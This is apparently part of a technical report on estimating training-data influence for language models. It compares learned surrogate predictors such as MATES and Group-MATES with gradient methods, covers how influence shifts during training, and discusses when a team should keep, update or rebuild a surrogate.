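Gradients take more compute in a larger target model, but the encoder can still learn from runs of a small model. A gradient in an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 times as many operations as one in the half-billion-parameter model, which by operation count would lower the full encoder's break-even point to about 1.1 million examples. Measured speeds suggest a smaller drop. At the rate Choe and colleagues reported for Llama 3, LoGra needs about 0.11 seconds for a 500-token example, only two and a half times as long as in Sun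 and colleagues' test, so the break-even point would be closer to 7 million.

This advantage could disappear if the encoder has to learn from runs of the large model, because its fixed compute would rise too. It could also disappear if LoGra computes its gradients in a small model, as Sun and colleagues did in some of their comparisons, because the target model's size would then not affect the compute either method needs.

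Unlike reuse, retraining the encoder makes it harder to save compute, because the team has to reach the break-even point again each time. With deliveries of 10,000 examples, the small version would have to last 48 deliveries without retraining to break even, and the full version about 1,700.

Influcoder, the closest successor to AirRep, needs far less preparation. Kachler and colleagues computed gradients for 3,000 training examples and 1,500 test examples in their main ranking experiment, while AirRep's full training run processes 10 million examples twice. Influcoder therefore uses less total compute than LoGra after only 25,000 examples. But a team that refitted the encoder for every delivery of 10,000 examples would use more compute than one that used LoGra throughout. Kachler and colleagues also don't compare Influcoder's accuracy with AirRep's.

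## What happens when the model or the kind of data changes

A surrogate reduces total compute only if it stays accurate long enough to save more compute than it took to build. Its predictions can go out of date even if they were exactly right at first, because a training example's influence depends on what the model has already learned.

### How one example can help, harm and then do nothing

Suppose a model predicts two properties of an animal, whether it moves and whether it flies, each as a number between 0 and 1. A dog moves but doesn't fly, and a sparrow does both. At first the model doesn't distinguish between the two animals, so a training step on the dog also changes the model's predictions for the sparrow. The table uses half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1.

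| Stage | Sparrow predictions before the step (moves, flies) | After a step on the dog | Change in the sparrow's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows nothing | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 | −0.095 |
| It knows that animals move | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.45 | +0.026 |
| It distinguishes dogs from sparrows | 1, 0.9 | 1, 0.9 | 0 |

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found the first two stages in a small network that learns the properties of animals and plants. The dog example helped the network with the sparrow while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt while it was learning to tell mammals from birds. They found the same pattern with leave-one-out retraining when they compared losses throughout training. When they removed examples for only a short part of the run, the losses changed most if that part coincided with the predicted peak in influence.

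Lee and colleagues then looked for similar changes in the Pythia language models. For each checkpoint, they sampled many nearby settings of the parameters and estimated the influence between two tokens from how their losses rose and fell together. Very early in training, the losses on opening and closing brackets tended to move in the same direction, but later they tended to move in opposite directions. The influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began to grow at about step 128, kept growing for some 30,000 steps and then fell. They didn't retrain the Pythia models to check these results, so the evidence is weaker than for the small network.

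These changes are a problem for any score that covers a whole run. In the example above, the first two rows add up to −0.069, which suggests that the dog is mildly helpful. But a team whose model has reached the second stage would be wrong to train on it.

### Rankings at different checkpoints

*MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) measured the influence of the same 80,000 texts at several points in the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model, and some texts moved thousands of places in the ranking. A Wikipedia passage about a football player's touchdown passes fell from second place at step 20,000 to about 23,000th by step 30,000. A blog story fell from first at step 10,000 to about 6,400th at step 20,000. A page on forklift training rose from around 6,000th at step 10,000 to second at step 40,000. The paper suggests that the model benefits first from simple narrative, then from facts and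 academic text, and later from rarer knowledge.

Four texts are little evidence for that sequence, and all of them come from the very top of a ranking, where large falls are common. If the scores at two checkpoints were roughly normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, a text ranked second at one would typically rank around 1,600th at the other. The football passage fell much further than that, but the correlations for whole samples of texts are better evidence that influence changes.

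### How MATES keeps its predictor up to date

MATES refits a small predictor as pretraining proceeds:

1. Train the language model on randomly chosen text for the first 10,000 steps.
2. Take 80,000 texts from outside the training pool. For each one, start from the current checkpoint, train for a single step on that text, and measure the loss on 1,024 reference examples. These come from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.
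3. Train BERT-base to predict the change in loss from the text.
4. Score every text in the pool with this predictor.
5. Select 20% of the pool at random, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be chosen, and train on the selection for 10,000 steps.
6. Return to step 2, this time with 20,000 labels, and continue training the existing predictor.

The label for a text *x* is:

label(*x*) = *L*(reference examples, current model) − *L*(reference examples, current model after one step on *x*)

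A positive label means the text helped. The label measures only the effect of one step, and later training may erase what the model learned from the text. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the label is close to TracIn's score at a single checkpoint.

Yu, Das and Xiong tested the labels by using them to choose data for a final 200 steps of training. Average accuracy on nine tasks was 45.6% with measured labels, 45.4% with the predictor's scores and 44.8% with DsDm, which uses gradient-based estimates from a fixed model. The predictor's scores did nearly as well as the measured labels, but the differences between all three methods are small, and 200 steps is still a short period of training.

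### Evidence that updating helps

Yu, Das and Xiong tested whether the updates were necessary by comparing MATES with predictors that they trained only once, on labels from a checkpoint at either step 10,000 or step 50,000. The rank correlation between predicted and measured influence stayed below 0.5 for the fixed predictors, but rose to about 0.7 at step 40,000 for MATES's updated predictor. They measured these correlations on texts that the predictors had not trained on but that came from the same web dataset, C4.

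The comparison probably overstates the benefit of fresh labels. By step 40,000 the updated predictor had learned from three more rounds of labels after the first 80,000. The fixed predictors also used checkpoints from a model trained on random data, so their labels came from a different run as well as a different step.

Updating more often made little difference. Between steps 40,000 and 50,000, a single update gave an average accuracy of 45.8%, compared with 45.7% for updates every 5,000 steps and 45.6% for updates every 2,500. Continuing from the previous predictor took less than half as many labels as starting again from the original BERT.

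The table shows average accuracy on the nine tasks after the full run, with the reported standard errors in brackets. SemDeDup removes texts whose embeddings are nearly the same and doesn't estimate influence.

| | 410 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 44.5 (1.3) | 46.4 (1.4) |
| SemDeDup | 45.2 (1.4) | 47.1 (1.4) |
| MATES | 45.8 (1.4) | 47.5 (1.4) |
| Selection as a share of MATES's total compute | 21.7% | 11.5% |

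The gains over random selection, 1.3 and 1.1 points, are probably real, unless they come from luck in the training runs, which the reported standard errors don't cover. Those errors are at least as large as the gains, but they appear to be typical values for a single task. If errors on the nine tasks are independent, the standard error of an average is about a third as large, or 0.45 points, and that of a difference between two averages is about 0.6. The gains are then around two standard errors. MATES also beat random selection on all nine tasks at the larger size. Removing near-duplicates was enough to get more than half of the improvement.

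MATES uses modest compute because BERT-base, rather than the language model, processes the pool. For a 410-million-parameter language model, the total was 8.11 × 10¹⁹ operations, including 6.35 × 10¹⁹ for pretraining. With LESS, which computes gradients for the pool, the total was 246 × 10¹⁹ and the accuracy was 44.6%. This comparison somewhat overstates MATES's advantage, because LESS must have covered far more data than the roughly 26 billion tokens MATES scores per round, or used several checkpoints. Still, one gradient pass over 26 billion tokens would take about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about as much as the whole pretraining run.

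Computing each label takes seven or eight times as many operations as computing one gradient on the same text, because the model has to process all the reference examples again after every trial step. A team with few reference examples would need less extra computation. A team that has many could use gradient dot products as labels instead and keep the rest of the cycle.

### Scoring texts as a group

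MATES treats every text's contribution as independent, so it can select many texts that teach the same thing. In Group-MATES, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, label pairs of texts instead. They train the current model on one text and then on another, and record the total fall in the reference loss. An encoder turns each text into an embedding and an individual score, *s*, and the prediction for the pair is:

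pair score = *s*₁ − *α* × (similarity/*β* − 1) × *s*₂

The similarity is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. *α* and *β* are learned and both start at 1, so the formula is initially *s*₁ + (1 − similarity) × *s*₂. If each text has an individual score of 1, the pair then scores 1 when the embeddings are identical, 2 when they are unrelated and 3 when they are opposite.

Group-MATES divides the pool into 10,000 clusters and selects texts from each, one at a time. It scores a candidate by summing its pair scores with the texts already selected. With *α* and *β* at 1, this ranks candidates by their own score minus the average, over the selected texts, of similarity times score. Because this penalty is an average, it does little to exclude duplicates. If a cluster already has 100 selected texts, a duplicate of one of them that is unrelated to the other 99 loses only a hundredth of that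 text's score.

The predictor also finds redundancy more reliably than texts that strengthen each other. One of Yu, Peng and colleagues' examples of the latter is a problem that requires a greatest common divisor and a text that defines one. The two share a topic, but the formula can represent their combined benefit only if their embeddings have negative similarity. This is the same difficulty as in Guu and colleagues' example about Paris, France and Europe, although pairs at least provide measurements of such effects.

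Yu, Peng and colleagues tested the method on DCLM, a web dataset that its developers had already filtered heavily. The score below is the average over 22 tasks, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.

| | 412 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.214 | 0.295 |
| Educational-quality classifier | 0.218 | 0.293 |
| MATES | 0.223 | 0.303 |
| Group-MATES | 0.235 | 0.307 |
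| Selection as a share of Group-MATES's total compute | 12.2% | 6.7% |

Without the similarity term, the smaller model scored 0.227, so the term accounts for about a third of the gain over random selection. The advantage over MATES shrank from 0.0125 with the smaller model to 0.004 with the larger one, and Yu, Peng and colleagues give no standard errors for these scores. The final version of the paper, *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining*, adds a 3-billion-parameter model and takes its labels from sampled stretches of training. It reports scores 3.5–9.4% higher than with random selection, nearly double the improvement from the best methods that score texts individually.

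The classifier in the second row is a fixed predictor of how educational a text is, trained on a large language model's ratings. It works well on less filtered web data, but on DCLM it barely beat random selection at one size and fell slightly below it at the other. Filtering had probably already removed most of the texts that the classifier is good at rejecting. An influence predictor could lose its value in the same way when a team moves from a raw pool to an already cleaned one, even if the language model stays the same.

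### Labels from a smaller model

If a small model and a large one benefit from the same data, the team can collect labels from the small model and use the same surrogate for the large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten training sets and compared their losses on six test sets. Across the training sets, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model generally correlated highly with those of a 760-million-parameter model, although the small model took 175 times less compute to train. The correlation held even on some tasks where the small model did no better than guessing. Models with 40 million parameters were less reliable, and their losses correlated poorly with the large model's on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests.

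Individual examples are harder to rank than ten training sets as different as Wikipedia and filtered web text. Khaddaj and colleagues studied a problem closer to the team's, using image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores in small networks and used them to predict how the largest network would respond to random subsets of its training data. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the small networks were 1,000 times smaller than the largest. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply once they were more than 1,000 times smaller.

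Selecting data was more demanding. When Khaddaj and colleagues used scores from smaller models to choose pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit began to shrink once the smaller model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large one's. The chosen data still beat random selection at every size they tried. A high correlation across broad datasets therefore doesn't guarantee that a tiny model will select data as well as the large one would. AirRep's transfer from half a billion to 7 billion parameters is more direct evidence for learned surrogates, but it concerns fine-tuning within one model family.

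The settings of the small runs matter too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. A small change in the learning rate reversed which of the two was better for a 125-million-parameter model. They explain the reversal with an approximation for one training step:

change in test loss ≈ −*η* × (alignment of the training and test gradients) + (*η*²/2) × (curvature along the training gradient)

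Here *η* is the learning rate. Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 2 and a curvature of 20, and dataset B has an alignment of 1.5 and a curvature of 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.019 and B by 0.015. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.10 and B by 0.13, so B is now the better choice.

Wang and colleagues propose training the small model with a very low learning rate, so that the first term dominates. Across 23 versions of pretraining data, this raised the rank correlation between the small model's losses and those of a 1-billion-parameter model to above 0.95. The larger model's learning rate and other settings had been tuned for each dataset, as developers would do in practice. Wang and colleagues prove a version of the result only for a simplified type of network, and they rank whole datasets rather than individual examples. Still, a team that collects surrogate labels from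 small runs should check that its rankings hold when the learning rate changes.

### Compressing the target model

Another option is to build the small model from the large one. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* describes IProX, which replaces each large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. The usual method keeps the new weights as close as possible to the old ones, but in a small test network it damaged influence scores much sooner than it damaged the loss. IProX therefore penalizes errors more where a layer's inputs are large and the loss is sensitive to its outputs. A short second stage trains the compressed model to match the original's gradients and predictions.

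The table shows each target model's average accuracy on three benchmarks after fine-tuning on the highest-scoring 5% of examples. The columns differ in which model computed the scores.

| Target model | Target itself | Smaller model from the same family | Most compressed IProX model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 49.05 | 47.35 (1 billion) | 47.54 (1.3 billion) |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 45.16 | 44.12 (1 billion) | 45.65 (1.6 billion) |
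| Qwen3, 4 billion | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7 billion) | 64.18 (1.5 billion) |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5 billion) | 60.43 (3.3 billion) |

IProX did better in every row, but its model was the smaller of the two only for Qwen3. The saving is also limited. Scoring the data for Llama took about 90 minutes with the target model and 43 to 51 minutes with IProX, including building the compressed model. IProX leaves the embedding and output layers at full size, and quality falls sharply if the thin matrices are too thin.

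In the same experiments, a learned surrogate modelled on MATES scored lower than lightly compressed IProX models, averaging 45.70 against 48.97 on Llama and 44.76 against 47.06 on Gemma. It took less compute, but on Llama it also scored below the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model. Most of the gap came from TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test for which the selection methods had only nine reference examples. Gradients may be safer when a team has a modest pool and very few examples of what it wants the model to learn.

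### Keeping, updating or rebuilding a surrogate

What the team should do depends on what has changed:

| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A little more training on similar data | Keep the surrogate |
| Much more training, or clear progress on the skill being tested | Collect new labels from the current model and continue training the surrogate |
| A new kind of training data | Label a sample of the new data and add it to the surrogate's training set |
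| A new test set | Rebuild a surrogate that gives one score for the whole test set; keep one that reads test examples, after checking it |
| A larger model from the same family | Keep the surrogate provisionally and check it on the larger model |
| An unrelated model, or a move from fine-tuning to pretraining | Rebuild, unless a check shows that the old scores still work |

The team's delivery of 10,000 examples has about a thousandth as much text as MATES trains on between updates, so one delivery is unlikely to change the whole ranking. It could still change the scores of examples that teach the same things. If the delivery consists of legal contracts and the model learns to read them, further contracts will probably help less than the surrogate predicts.

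New kinds of data require more caution, since GPTfluence's rankings were mostly unreliable on out-of-distribution examples. The surrogate also needs new labels for examples from the new source. If the new data are contracts, for example, relabelling old trivia questions with the current model would correct for changes in the model but give the surrogate no information about contracts.

A new test set can change the labels even when the model and the training data stay the same. When Yu, Das and Xiong replaced LAMBADA with a set of school science questions, the share of texts with a positive label fell by more than 20 percentage points.

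The team can check an old surrogate by scoring a random sample of new examples with the current model and comparing the resulting ranking with the surrogate's. With 400 examples, the standard error of the correlation between the rankings is at most about 0.05. If the surrogate learned from gradient scores, computing 400 of them takes less than a minute for an 8-billion-parameter model at LoGra's measured speed. Computing 400 of MATES's one-step labels would take about 17 minutes on one processor, even for a 1-billion-parameter model.

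The larger the pool, the smaller the drop in correlation that justifies an update. If predicted and true scores are roughly normal, the fifth of examples with the highest predicted scores have an average true score that exceeds the mean by 1.4 standard deviations times the correlation. A fall in correlation from 0.7 to 0.5 therefore loses about 29% of the benefit of selection. That loss would easily justify 20,000 new labels for a pool of 100 million examples, but not for a delivery of 10,000, which the team could score directly with fewer gradients than the update would need.
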